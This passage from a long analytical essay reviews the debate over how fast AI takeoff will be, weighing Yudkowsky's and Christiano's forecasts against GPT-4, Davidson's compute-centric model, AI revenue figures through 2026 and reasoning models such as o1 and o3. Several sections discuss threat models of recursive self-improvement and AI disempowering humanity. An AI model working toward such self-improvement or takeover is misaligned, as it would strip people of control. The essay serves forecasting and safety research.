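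GPT-4 changed Yudkowsky's mind about some things. Two weeks after its release, he published an article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train AI, lowered over the years to offset better algorithms. In an interview the next day, he said that he had not expected developers to get this far by "stacking more layers", meaning making the same kind of network bigger. He no longer knew whether the approach could lead to human-level AI. He thought GPT-5 would probably not end the world, but was no longer willing to say the same of GPT-6.

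When the interviewer asked whether this made him more inclined to expect a gradual takeoff, Yudkowsky said he now expected "a bit more" that AI would linger near human level, with strange results. He said GPT-4 had already spent longer there than he had pictured. He thought his earlier mistake was predictable, because it is easier to imagine an AI with every ability than one with an odd selection of them. When asked how long this stage would last, he shrugged. He said an AI no better than people at building AI might have to wait for the next giant training run, but one that programmed better than anybody might not stay near human level for long.

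GPT-4's ability made him think that existing methods might reach dangerous AI, which was an update about timelines. He made a separate update about takeoff, moving towards Christiano's view, because GPT-4's odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses made him expect a somewhat longer stage near human level. He had made no firm prediction about that stage in 2021, so GPT-4 did not falsify one. He also said that his model of intelligence had changed "very little", and he still expected AI to improve explosively once it was better than people at building AI.

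The gradual side had been more definite about language models. One participant in the 2021 conversations who leaned towards Christiano did not think GPT-3 lacked any "core of generality", and expected it to "gracefully glide up" to human level. GPT-4 fits that expectation better than it fits Yudkowsky's doubts about stacking layers. But the same person described the end result as a "foom-ing intelligence", so the prediction was about progress before takeoff and allowed for an intelligence explosion afterwards.

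A reader of those conversations had suggested a stricter test. If OpenAI did not make its next model much bigger, as was rumoured, someone extending the trend should expect a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and design secret, so outsiders could not check whether it was much bigger than GPT-3.

### Slow takeoff as a reason to start early

In February 2023, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought the "safest quadrant" was short timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI) combined with slow takeoff. OpenAI defined AGI as AI generally smarter than humans.

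The case for starting early rests on what AI researchers call a compute overhang. If nobody works out how to build AGI until 2045, chipmakers will have kept making faster chips in the meantime, so the first developer to succeed can immediately train a much larger version or run a vast number of copies. If somebody succeeds in 2030, fewer and slower chips will be available, and further progress will have to wait for new ones. Altman also thought developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon.

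OpenAI's statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented repeated releases as a way to keep the transition gradual, with each one giving people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were relatively low. OpenAI had described ChatGPT in the same terms at its launch, so the explanation predated ChatGPT's success.

Although OpenAI preferred a slow takeoff, it warned in the same statement that AI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. It expected even a transition that started slowly to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not be used to test that forecast, because neither came from those stages.

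ChatGPT helped expose a weakness in the overhang argument, which assumes that the supply of chips grows at its own pace while AI developers wait. A successful product gives investors a reason to pay for more chips, so starting early can increase the supply available to a later, more capable model. How far this offsets the benefit of starting early depends on how much of the extra hardware is already in use when that model arrives. The argument was also convenient for OpenAI, since it made the company's commercial plans look like a safety measure.

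### Pope and Belrose against sudden takeoff

In March 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope answered Yudkowsky's Bankless interview with *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Pope was less worried about AI than Yudkowsky, but a reader who summarised the post noted that he was also more optimistic that current methods could scale to AGI. If GPT-4's success supported Pope on this point, it was also a reason to expect AGI sooner.

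The following month, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) challenged Yudkowsky's favourite precedent, human evolution. Christiano had argued that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. Pope's explanation is that nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, because only its genes were passed on. He assumes two updates to the brain per second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates for every step of evolution. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, some of that learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

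On this account, human abilities exploded because a huge store of wasted learning suddenly became usable. AI developers have no such store. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and Pope doubted that all of OpenAI's preliminary tuning for GPT-4 used as much as the final run. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected that people would have to give up most arguments from history if they could cite only precedents whose exact mechanism carries over. That is fair as a general rule, but Pope's comparison still makes this precedent much weaker, and anyone who expects a similar jump in AI needs to identify what is being wasted on a similar scale.

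Pope still thought AI could take off fast, either by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data. In the first case, he expected progress to speed up sharply around the time AI began contributing more than people did. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study beforehand. His argument refutes one reason for expecting sudden takeoff, but recursive self-improvement remains another.

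Nora Belrose went further that September in *AI pause will likely backfire*, describing slow takeoff as the default. The essay relies on Christiano's arguments, the mirage paper on emergent abilities, and the fact that each further gain from scale takes a larger increase in computing power. Belrose argued that in a slow takeoff each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, so researchers can use well-tested older systems to help align the new one. Belrose therefore concluded that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI lay in fast takeoff, whereas Christiano thought the danger was nearly independent of takeoff speed.

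Belrose argued against a pause because it could create a compute overhang. If governments stop large training runs but not chip research, and performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Lifting the pause all at once would let training runs use all of that improvement immediately. The argument works best against a badly designed pause, because a slow enough return to training would reduce the jump. It also shows that Belrose thought policy could still make takeoff sudden and did not take GPT-4 as proof that it had to be gradual.

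### The accelerationists' feedback loop

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the founders of effective accelerationism, writing as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, described technology and markets as a self-reinforcing process leading to a "technocapital singularity". They wanted to hasten it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed both founders among his inspirations in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wanted to put intelligence and energy into a positive feedback loop and drive both "to infinity".

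Yudkowsky feared a positive feedback loop too, but Andreessen disagreed with him about what it would do to people. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published that June, Andreessen called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code and has no goals of its own. He also asked what could falsify that fear. The question was reasonable, since Yudkowsky's theory was compatible with almost any course of events before the end. But Andreessen gave no dates or growth rates for his own loop, so a chatbot's popularity could not confirm it either. People can want acceleration without expecting a gradual takeoff, and neither of these texts forecast one.

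### Davidson's three years

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quantified the loop in a model of a continuous but steep takeoff. He published his report two months after ChatGPT's release, but a study of that size takes so long to write and review that he must have worked out most of it before ChatGPT came out. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains the main conclusions. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where visitors can change the assumptions.

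Davidson's model ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Its most important input is the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. AI "could" do work if a firm would profit from using it for that work after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation, whether or not any firm has done so. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all the work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 per cent. He thought training it with 2020 algorithms would take about 10³⁶ operations, some 300 billion times the largest training run he knew of.

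The remaining inputs, including spending on training runs, chip research and better algorithms, determine how quickly developers cross the gap. Older forecasts had assumed steady exponential progress in chips and algorithms. Davidson instead made progress in both depend on the amount of research, using equations from economics in which each improvement takes more work than the last. His model therefore already includes the kind of diminishing returns that Belrose cited as an argument for slow takeoff.

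Davidson's model has two feedback loops. Better AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs and more research, and AI also does a growing share of the research. In one rough example, by the time AGI arrives, doubling the quality of AI software takes 4 million years of human research, a hundred times more than today. But a developer with enough computers to train AGI can run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of those computers. If each copy works as fast as a person, the doubling time works out to about two weeks, though Davidson put it at about a month.

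That calculation assumes that 100 million researchers do not get in each other's way or have to wait for experiments and new chips. The full model includes penalties for both. One parameter governs how far plentiful AI labour can make up for tasks that AI cannot do. In a stripped-down version with the value Davidson chose, suppose AI does a share s of research tasks at unlimited speed, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research can then speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s)²:

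| Share of research tasks that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 80% | 25 times |
| 90% | 100 times |

In Davidson's model, automating the first fifth of research has little effect, while going from 80 to 90 per cent quadruples the limit on how fast research can go. AI's share of the work can therefore rise steadily and still produce an explosion near the end, because the remaining human tasks limit the pace until they are automated too. Davidson also expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work, so by the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would be doing more than a fifth of AI research.

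His central estimate was that crossing the gap would take about three years, which means effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year. He thought growth would probably exceed fivefold a year, a rate at which crossing the gap would take nearly six years, and could reach a hundredfold, at which it would take two. Even assuming no jump in progress, he gave about a 15 per cent chance that takeoff would last less than a year and 60 per cent that it would last less than five. The main reason to expect a longer takeoff is that AI has different strengths from people, so it might automate the tasks that suit it long before it can do the rest.

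Takeoff in this model is gradual, because weaker AI contributes to the work before stronger AI arrives, but it is also very fast. If AI remained under human control, Davidson thought firms would take about ten years to go from using it for 20 per cent of tasks to using it for more than 95 per cent. He expected superintelligence within a year of AGI unless people chose to slow down, so it would arrive while most firms were less than halfway through adopting earlier AI. He gave a 15 per cent chance to an outcome close to the one Yudkowsky had described, in which AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, about 3 per cent of world output, before it could disempower humanity.

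ChatGPT soon made one assumption in Davidson's model look wrong. For simplicity, the model assumes that investors wake up to AI at a single moment, which Davidson had guessed would come around 2034. Investors began rushing into AI in 2023. This was evidence for shorter timelines, but it may also be a reason to expect a slower takeoff. The fastest takeoffs in the model depend on developers suddenly using a much larger share of the world's chips once AI has proved valuable. If they already use that share before AI can do a fifth of all work, they have less room to increase it later.

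GPT-4 could also be read as evidence for a faster takeoff. If its success means that AGI needs less computing power than Davidson assumed, there is less room for a wide gap between AI that does a fifth of the work and AI that does all of it. Cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 10³¹ made takeoff significantly faster in his model. Altman had associated early AGI with slow takeoff, but he was imagining people starting sooner on a task of the same difficulty. Davidson found a similar pattern when he held the difficulty fixed: when takeoff was two years shorter, full automation came three years later. So someone who expected AI sooner because of GPT-4 could reasonably expect a faster takeoff if AGI had turned out to be easier, or a slower one if people had merely begun spending on it earlier.

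## AI revenue and economic growth as a test, from 2023

Investors rushed into AI after ChatGPT's release, which gave both sides new figures to argue over. Christiano's 2018 prediction was about world output, and AI was still too small a part of the economy to move it. In a short forum post in 2023, he proposed a test that could give results sooner, based on how much money AI earns before takeoff, and guessed at AI revenue for that year. He probably wrote the post in the spring or later, because readers who replied were already discussing GPT-4.

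### Counting revenue by factors of ten

Most people in the debate agree that growth becomes explosive at some point, so Christiano asked how large AI's economic effect would be before then. He measured it by the yearly revenue of "general and giant deep learning systems", which in practice mostly meant large language models. On the gradual view, this revenue grows to tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI can double world output annually. People who expect sudden takeoff say only that the figure will be smaller, so Christiano guessed a range for their view, from $10 million, for a project by something like ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just below the gradual forecast.

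The range runs from 10⁷ to 10¹³ dollars, which is six tenfold steps. Christiano spread the sudden view's probability evenly over them, so each step has a one-in-six chance of being the one in which takeoff begins. Suppose yearly revenue has reached R dollars without a takeoff. Then 13 − log₁₀ R steps remain, and the sudden view gave this outcome a probability of (13 − log₁₀ R) / 6. The gradual view made it practically certain. The likelihood ratio in favour of gradual takeoff is therefore:

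6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

At $1 billion a year, log₁₀ R is 9, so four tenfold steps remain before $10 trillion and the ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. It reaches 2 at $10 billion and 3 at $100 billion. Each step multiplies the ratio by more than the one before, from 1.2 for the step from $10 million to $100 million to 2 for the step from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Revenue of $10 trillion would refute this form of the sudden view.

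Christiano expected revenue of around $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later, if not sooner, and both guesses were good. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI reached a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. The two companies' combined revenue then tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, to about $30 billion a year. It passed $10 billion at the early end of Christiano's range.

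### The ratio at 2026 revenue

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year on 31 October 2026, according to a stock-market filing described in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's was running at $50 billion or $70 billion, depending on the accounting. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that if a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain such sales. The $70 billion figure is an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic counts its own.

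Christiano also offered a more generous version of his test, in which the sudden view's range extends to $100 trillion. That range covers seven tenfold steps, so the ratio is 7 / (14 − log₁₀ R).

| Yearly AI revenue | Ratio with a $10 trillion ceiling | Ratio with a $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.75 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 |
| $131 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026, each by its own accounting) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
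| $151 billion (both by Anthropic's accounting) | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| $200 billion (approximate size of the whole generative AI market) | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| $1 trillion (not yet reached) | 6 | 3.5 |

The latest figure for AI revenue is an August 2026 estimate by the research firm Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, that the market was approaching $200 billion a year. Christiano had warned that revenue is sensitive to unimportant accounting questions. The $20 billion disagreement about OpenAI is a good example, though it hardly matters on a logarithmic scale.

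These figures are also run rates rather than a year's actual sales. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the latest 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, so one strong month raises the figure quickly. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter comes to about $68 billion a year. Using that instead of $81 billion would lower the ratio by less than 0.1.

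A ratio of 3.3 is modest evidence. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should now give gradual takeoff 77 per cent. Someone who began 90 per cent confident in sudden takeoff should still give it 73 per cent, and someone who began at 99.9 per cent should barely change their estimate. Revenue has grown about 150-fold since Christiano wrote, but this has moved the odds by a factor of only about 2.2. In a 2025 forum discussion, a commenter who expected a fairly gradual takeoff made a similar estimate, that the boom in AI investment was evidence of about two to one for gradual takeoff.

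Christiano suggested that spending might be a more reliable measure than revenue, and the 2021 debate included firmer predictions about spending. Yudkowsky had said that his view came close to ruling out trillions of dollars of investment in AI research. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that by late 2026 Anthropic alone had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Much of that capacity will serve customers rather than research, so this commitment alone does not settle whether Yudkowsky was wrong. But if other large developers are spending on anything like the same scale, his statement looks wrong or close to it.

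Anthropic's accounts also fit Christiano's claim that no firm would spend $1 billion on a new AI product and soon earn $100 billion a year. The company's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $81 billion in 22 months, which is close to the kind of leap he had ruled out, but its costs grew too. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $17.5 billion to earn $17 billion. Christiano argued that competitors would invest heavily in anything so profitable before one firm could make enormous profits from a small investment, and so far no firm has done so.

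The investment totals call for some caution because Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud spending. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

### Byrnes and the half-life of tritium

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects sudden takeoff, replied that Christiano had invented a prediction for him. Byrnes did not think language models were early versions of artificial general intelligence. He expected it to come instead from systems that could keep working out new ideas, learn them permanently and build on them without going wrong. Once people widely understood how to build such systems, he thought superintelligence would probably follow within two years. These views did not imply any particular level of revenue from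 language models in the meantime.

Byrnes compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be silly to treat the law as predicting a half-life between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, with equal probability for each factor of ten, and then count the measured value against the law. A physicist would use other knowledge to find the half-life, and Byrnes would likewise forecast AI revenue from what the models could do and how large their markets were.

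Christiano accepted that a theory of general intelligence might make no predictions about revenue, but he thought a claim about takeoff speed had to make some. If language models transformed the world before general intelligence arrived, that would be a gradual takeoff, whatever happened next. So anyone who expects a sudden takeoff must believe that earlier AI will stay below some level of impact, and have some probability distribution over that level. That seems right to me by definition, but it doesn't show that the distribution should be even.

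Byrnes objected most to the lower end of the range. The translation industry was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s. He thought that nobody reasonable could have predicted AI would stall below $1 billion a year, and that reaching that figure was therefore not evidence of anything. If the range starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, it covers four steps rather than six, and the ratio at $151 billion falls from 3.3 to 2.2. If somebody puts all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the ratio is still exactly 1, and all the evidence will come during that last step.

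Christiano allowed for that last possibility but asked what principle would make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible. He did not think it had been obvious in advance that a network trained to imitate text could handle customer support or write useful code. If such systems kept becoming more useful each year, he would grow more sceptical of a fundamental divide between them and general intelligence. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by language models, himself included, should update their views, but he said they should do so based on what the models could do, and he did not see what the revenue figure added.

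Another commenter defended Yudkowsky on similar grounds, arguing that if weak and strong kinds of thinking differ, what matters is whether a model's output shows the strong kind, which sales figures don't measure. The commenter granted that Christiano's side deserved some credit, but saw no reason for a confident person to publicize so small an update. Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much evidence as people usually get in messy subjects. Ten such factors would take someone from 99.9 per cent confidence to 50 per cent, so a person who ignores each one as too small will never change their mind.

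### Why revenue can count only one way

Under Christiano's method, no revenue figure can count as evidence for sudden takeoff until takeoff happens. He illustrated this with an example in which Alice thinks the world will end at a fixed time and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment before then. Bob's view becomes less likely with every day that the world survives, and only the end of the world could count in its favour.

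The arithmetic is fair to both views, although it may sound rigged. Someone who gave them equal odds when AI revenue was $10 million a year should have seen a 35 per cent chance of takeoff before revenue reached $151 billion, which would have proved the sudden view right. In the other 65 per cent of cases, where revenue reaches that level without takeoff, the probability of gradual takeoff rises to 77 per cent. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.77 gives 0.5, the probability the person started with. A takeoff at any step would have confirmed the sudden view, so that view loses a little probability at each step without one.

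The method doesn't account for how capable AI has become. The significance of $151 billion in revenue depends on whether takeoff is a year away or still far off. People who expect sudden takeoff have used this omission to argue that the same figures support their view.

### The case for sudden takeoff from the same figures

Christiano's 2018 test cannot be settled yet, because world output has not doubled over either four years or one. AI is also still too small a part of the economy for a result to be near. You and Bye described the generative AI market as around a thousandth of the world economy, though $200 billion is nearer two thousandths of world output, which is somewhat above $100 trillion a year.

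Even a very rapid rise in AI output would show up late in economic growth figures. Suppose AI output starts at 0.2 per cent of everything else and triples every year, while the rest of the economy stands still. AI then adds about 0.4 per cent to world output in the first year, 1.2 per cent in the second, 3.5 per cent in the third and 10 per cent in the fourth. Statisticians would struggle to distinguish the first year's increase from ordinary variation, yet AI would match the rest of the economy in a little under six years. You and Bye do a similar calculation for revenue, which they call very naive, but they point out that either AI's growth slows within about six years or AI will have reshaped the entire economy.

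The pace of growth also matters because Christiano's boundary between gradual and sudden takeoff depends on it. He calculated that AI output that tripled every year would fall just on the gradual side, and output that quadrupled would fall on the sudden side. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Two companies' revenue is a poor proxy for total AI output, and nobody knows how long such growth can last. Each revenue milestone that passes without a takeoff still favours the gradual view, but reaching the milestones faster makes it more likely that takeoff will count as sudden by Christiano's test.

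Christiano's forecast of gradual takeoff is hardest to defend if superintelligence comes soon. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance that it would arrive within a year if developers did not slow down. Even if AI revenue grew tenfold in that year, it would reach only about $2 trillion, or less than 2 per cent of world output. Christiano had expected AI to push economic growth to something like 50 per cent a year well before the most powerful systems existed. If superintelligence then doubled output within a year, takeoff would be sudden by his own definition.

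The "if" matters because superintelligence might need several years to build the factories and robots that raise output. World output could then double over four years before it doubled over one, and takeoff would count as gradual even though AI's abilities had risen sharply within months. Anyone who cites the 2018 test should therefore say whether they care about warning before superintelligence or about the path of the economy after it.

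Several people argued for sudden takeoff in forum discussions. One participant, who admitted being mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would turn out false, if somebody could settle the terms. The participant argued that developers were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value, and that automated AI research would widen the gap. If the offer meant staking two to win one, it implied at least a two in three chance that the predictions were false. Christiano had already put that chance as high as 40 to 50 per cent. The participant also noted that somebody who wins a bet on a catastrophic takeoff may not be able to collect.

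Eight years after Christiano's essay, another participant asked what anyone could have learned about takeoff speed, given that AI had made no discernible difference to world output. Takeoff in Christiano's sense had not begun, so nobody had observed whether it was gradual. Someone else suggested in reply that it had begun under conditions nobody had modelled, because AI was already better than most people at some things and was speeding up programming and mathematics. The questioner answered that weaker AI had plainly not transformed the world yet, so anyone who thought takeoff was under way, or only a few years off, was describing a fast takeoff.

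In a separate exchange, commenters disagreed about whether AI revenue supported Yudkowsky's view or Christiano's. One thought AI's economic effects were surprisingly small for such capable models, and counted this in Yudkowsky's favour. Another answered that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4 per cent of US output and growing at least threefold a year, which was more than Yudkowsky's view would suggest. This second commenter understood Christiano to have expected over $10 trillion of revenue before AI could easily take over the world. The commenter now thought that unlikely, but considered over $1 trillion likely, which would be closer to Christiano's view on a logarithmic scale.

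That verdict depends on the figure one assigns to Yudkowsky. On a logarithmic scale, $1 trillion is closer to Christiano's $10 trillion only if Yudkowsky expected less than $100 billion. He never gave a number for AI as a whole, though he had allowed for a chatbot industry of about $100 billion. The first commenter's stronger point was that somebody who learned in 2021 how capable AI would be a few years later would probably have expected the output test to be settled, or nearly so. AI's abilities have outpaced its economic effects by more than most people on either side foresaw.

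### Slower revenue growth and faster AI progress

In the second half of 2026, the gap seemed to widen. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter but by 47 per cent in the third, Nolan reported. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion. Meanwhile, AI appeared to be improving faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its main estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reporting that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. In November, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if the pace of progress had doubled.

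The two findings differ partly because they cover different periods. METR compared a whole year with the period before it, while the revenue slowdown was from one spring to the following summer. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold during 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion, and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026, to $81 billion. So revenue growth was also slightly faster than before over roughly the period in which METR found faster progress.

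The spring's pace could not have lasted. Growth of 144 per cent a quarter multiplies revenue by about 35 in a year, and two years of it would have taken Anthropic's revenue from $81 billion to around $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy. The slower rate of 47 per cent a quarter still multiplies revenue by more than four and a half in a year. In October the run rate rose another 14 per cent, though Anthropic warned investors that growth would slow, possibly sharply.

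Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and that growth would otherwise have been 52 per cent. A change in spending by the largest customers may explain more. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp on more than 85,000 American businesses, which show that spending by the heaviest users of AI peaked in July. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term supply.

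Before the third-quarter figures came out, You and Bye had described how such a slowdown could happen. They distinguish revenue from better AI from revenue from wider adoption of existing AI. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, seem to have become good enough for widespread use in late 2025, and revenue surged as companies adopted them. OpenAI's revenue had followed a similar pattern, growing more than tenfold after ChatGPT and then threefold in 2024. On this account, revenue arrives in waves, and a lull between them is weak evidence of how fast the underlying technology is improving.

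Benchmarks may also exaggerate what customers are getting. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI should be able to complete, based on benchmark scores, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The comparison does not concern revenue, but companies pay for work that AI finishes reliably in their own offices, so a gap of that size could limit spending.

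These explanations have opposite implications for takeoff. If AI is less useful than its scores suggest, the most powerful systems are probably further away, and the economy has more time to grow before they arrive. But weak sales don't imply such a delay if AI is as capable as it looks and customers are merely slow to adopt it. An AI developer can use its best model for its own research as soon as training ends, before any customer buys it.

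## Reasoning models and the mathematics olympiad bet, 2024–2025

In late 2024, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, offered a new way to improve language models just as progress from scaling up pre-training seemed to be slowing down. Developers had increased the computing power used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. Shortly afterwards, employees at leading companies told reporters that going far beyond GPT-4's scale had brought only modest gains, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) recounts.

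### What OpenAI changed

Developers already knew that language models did better at word problems when they wrote out the steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve those steps. The model attempts many problems, software checks the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. This training is easiest in mathematics and programming, where checking takes little effort. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that o1 got better at splitting hard steps into simpler ones, correcting mistakes and trying another approach when stuck.

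Longer reasoning also uses more computing power for each answer. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1's score rose smoothly with the logarithm of the computing power used in reinforcement learning and, separately, in answering. Each equal gain therefore required multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount.

Making many attempts at a problem is another way to use more computation to answer it. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 per cent of the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 per cent, and having a scoring program choose among 1,000 raised it to 93 per cent. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 for programming contests. At the 2024 programming olympiad, it scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The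 second score depended on a judge that could test whether a program was correct, so extra attempts help much less when answers are hard to check.

OpenAI announced o3 in December. The table compares it with o1 and with GPT-4o, the ordinary chatbot model that OpenAI used as a baseline. The o3 scores on Codeforces and GPQA come from the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*.

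| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9% | 45% | 74% | — |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,727 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 51% | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | 5% | 8–13% (with the smaller o1-mini) | 25–32% | 76–88% |

The gains were uneven. On MMLU, a set of exam questions once cited as an example of emergent ability, o1 scored 91 per cent and GPT-4o scored 88. On some writing tasks, people did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's.

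### Whether o3 broke the trend

The ARC-AGI result caused the most surprise. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 per cent. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called o3 a "step-function increase" in ability. It said that more computing power could not have brought GPT-4 to these results, and that further progress would come from new ideas.

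At the cheaper setting, o3 solved 75.7 per cent of the puzzles and cost about $26 a puzzle. With 172 times the computing power, it solved 87.5 per cent, roughly halving the failures, but cost $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

o3's result on the ARC puzzles was less of a jump for AI as a whole than for language models. Programs that searched through possible rules had reached up to 50 per cent years earlier, and a combination of cheap programs from a public contest could score 81 per cent on a similar set of puzzles. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Language models had been unusually weak at these puzzles, so a method that fixed the weakness produced an unusually large rise in their scores.

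The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and The Decoder reported that it scored 41 per cent at the low setting and 53 per cent at the medium setting. These scores were still well above the roughly 30 per cent around which ordinary reasoning models clustered, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. On the harder second edition of the test, the released model scored below 3 per cent. Someone who followed only publicly available models would have seen scores rise from 5 per cent for GPT-4o to around 30 for o1 and around 50 for o3, which is very fast progress but with a step in between.

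Neither side in the takeoff debate had ruled out a new method. Christiano had said in 2021 that new methods usually start out worse than the old ones and attract investment before they overtake them. Reasoning models fit this fairly well, since developers had been getting models to write out their steps for years and o1 was still worse value for many everyday tasks. o3 partly supported Yudkowsky's view, because it showed that a change of method could produce abilities that scale alone had not. However, he had described a threshold beyond which AI improves itself without much human help, and solving grid puzzles is not evidence that AI has crossed it.

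Forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive moved only a little. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that after o3, the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for general AI about a year earlier, to mid-2031, and the prediction market Manifold moved its date from 2030 to 2029. Both estimates had already been fluctuating by about that much. Reasoning models may have had a more lasting effect on the pace of progress, since Epoch AI later linked a broader acceleration to them.

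### Why costly answers might slow takeoff

Some also read o1 as a reason to expect a slower takeoff. In earlier scenarios such as Davidson's, running a human-level AI cost so much less than training it that the first developer to build one could immediately run a vast number of copies. The forum post *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* argued that o1 had undermined this picture. If ability also depends on the computing power used for each answer, the post argued, the first human-level AI will cost billions of dollars to train and millions to run. It would arrive sooner than without the new method, but people would have longer to study it before everybody had one.

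Forethought made the same point more carefully, arguing that if each answer takes a hundred times as much computing power, a developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the day training ends. The first system able to do a given job might even cost more than the person doing it. Researchers could then study it, and governments could see demonstrations of it, before it had much effect on the economy.

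In Davidson's rough example, 100 million copies of an AI double the quality of AI software in about two weeks. If each copy needs a hundred times as much computing power, the developer can run only a million copies, and the doubling takes about four years. If each needs a thousand times as much, it takes about forty years. Takeoff is therefore more likely to be gradual if the computing power needed per copy stays high.

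Running costs have tended to fall quickly, though. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* estimates that they fall about tenfold a year for a given level of performance. At that rate, the cheaper o3 setting would match the $5 human price in about nine months, and the $4,560 setting in about three years. A hundredfold increase in running costs would delay Davidson's army of researchers by about two years, or less if AI helped lower costs. The argument is therefore stronger evidence that takeoff could start with an expensive, closely watched stage than that this stage would last long.

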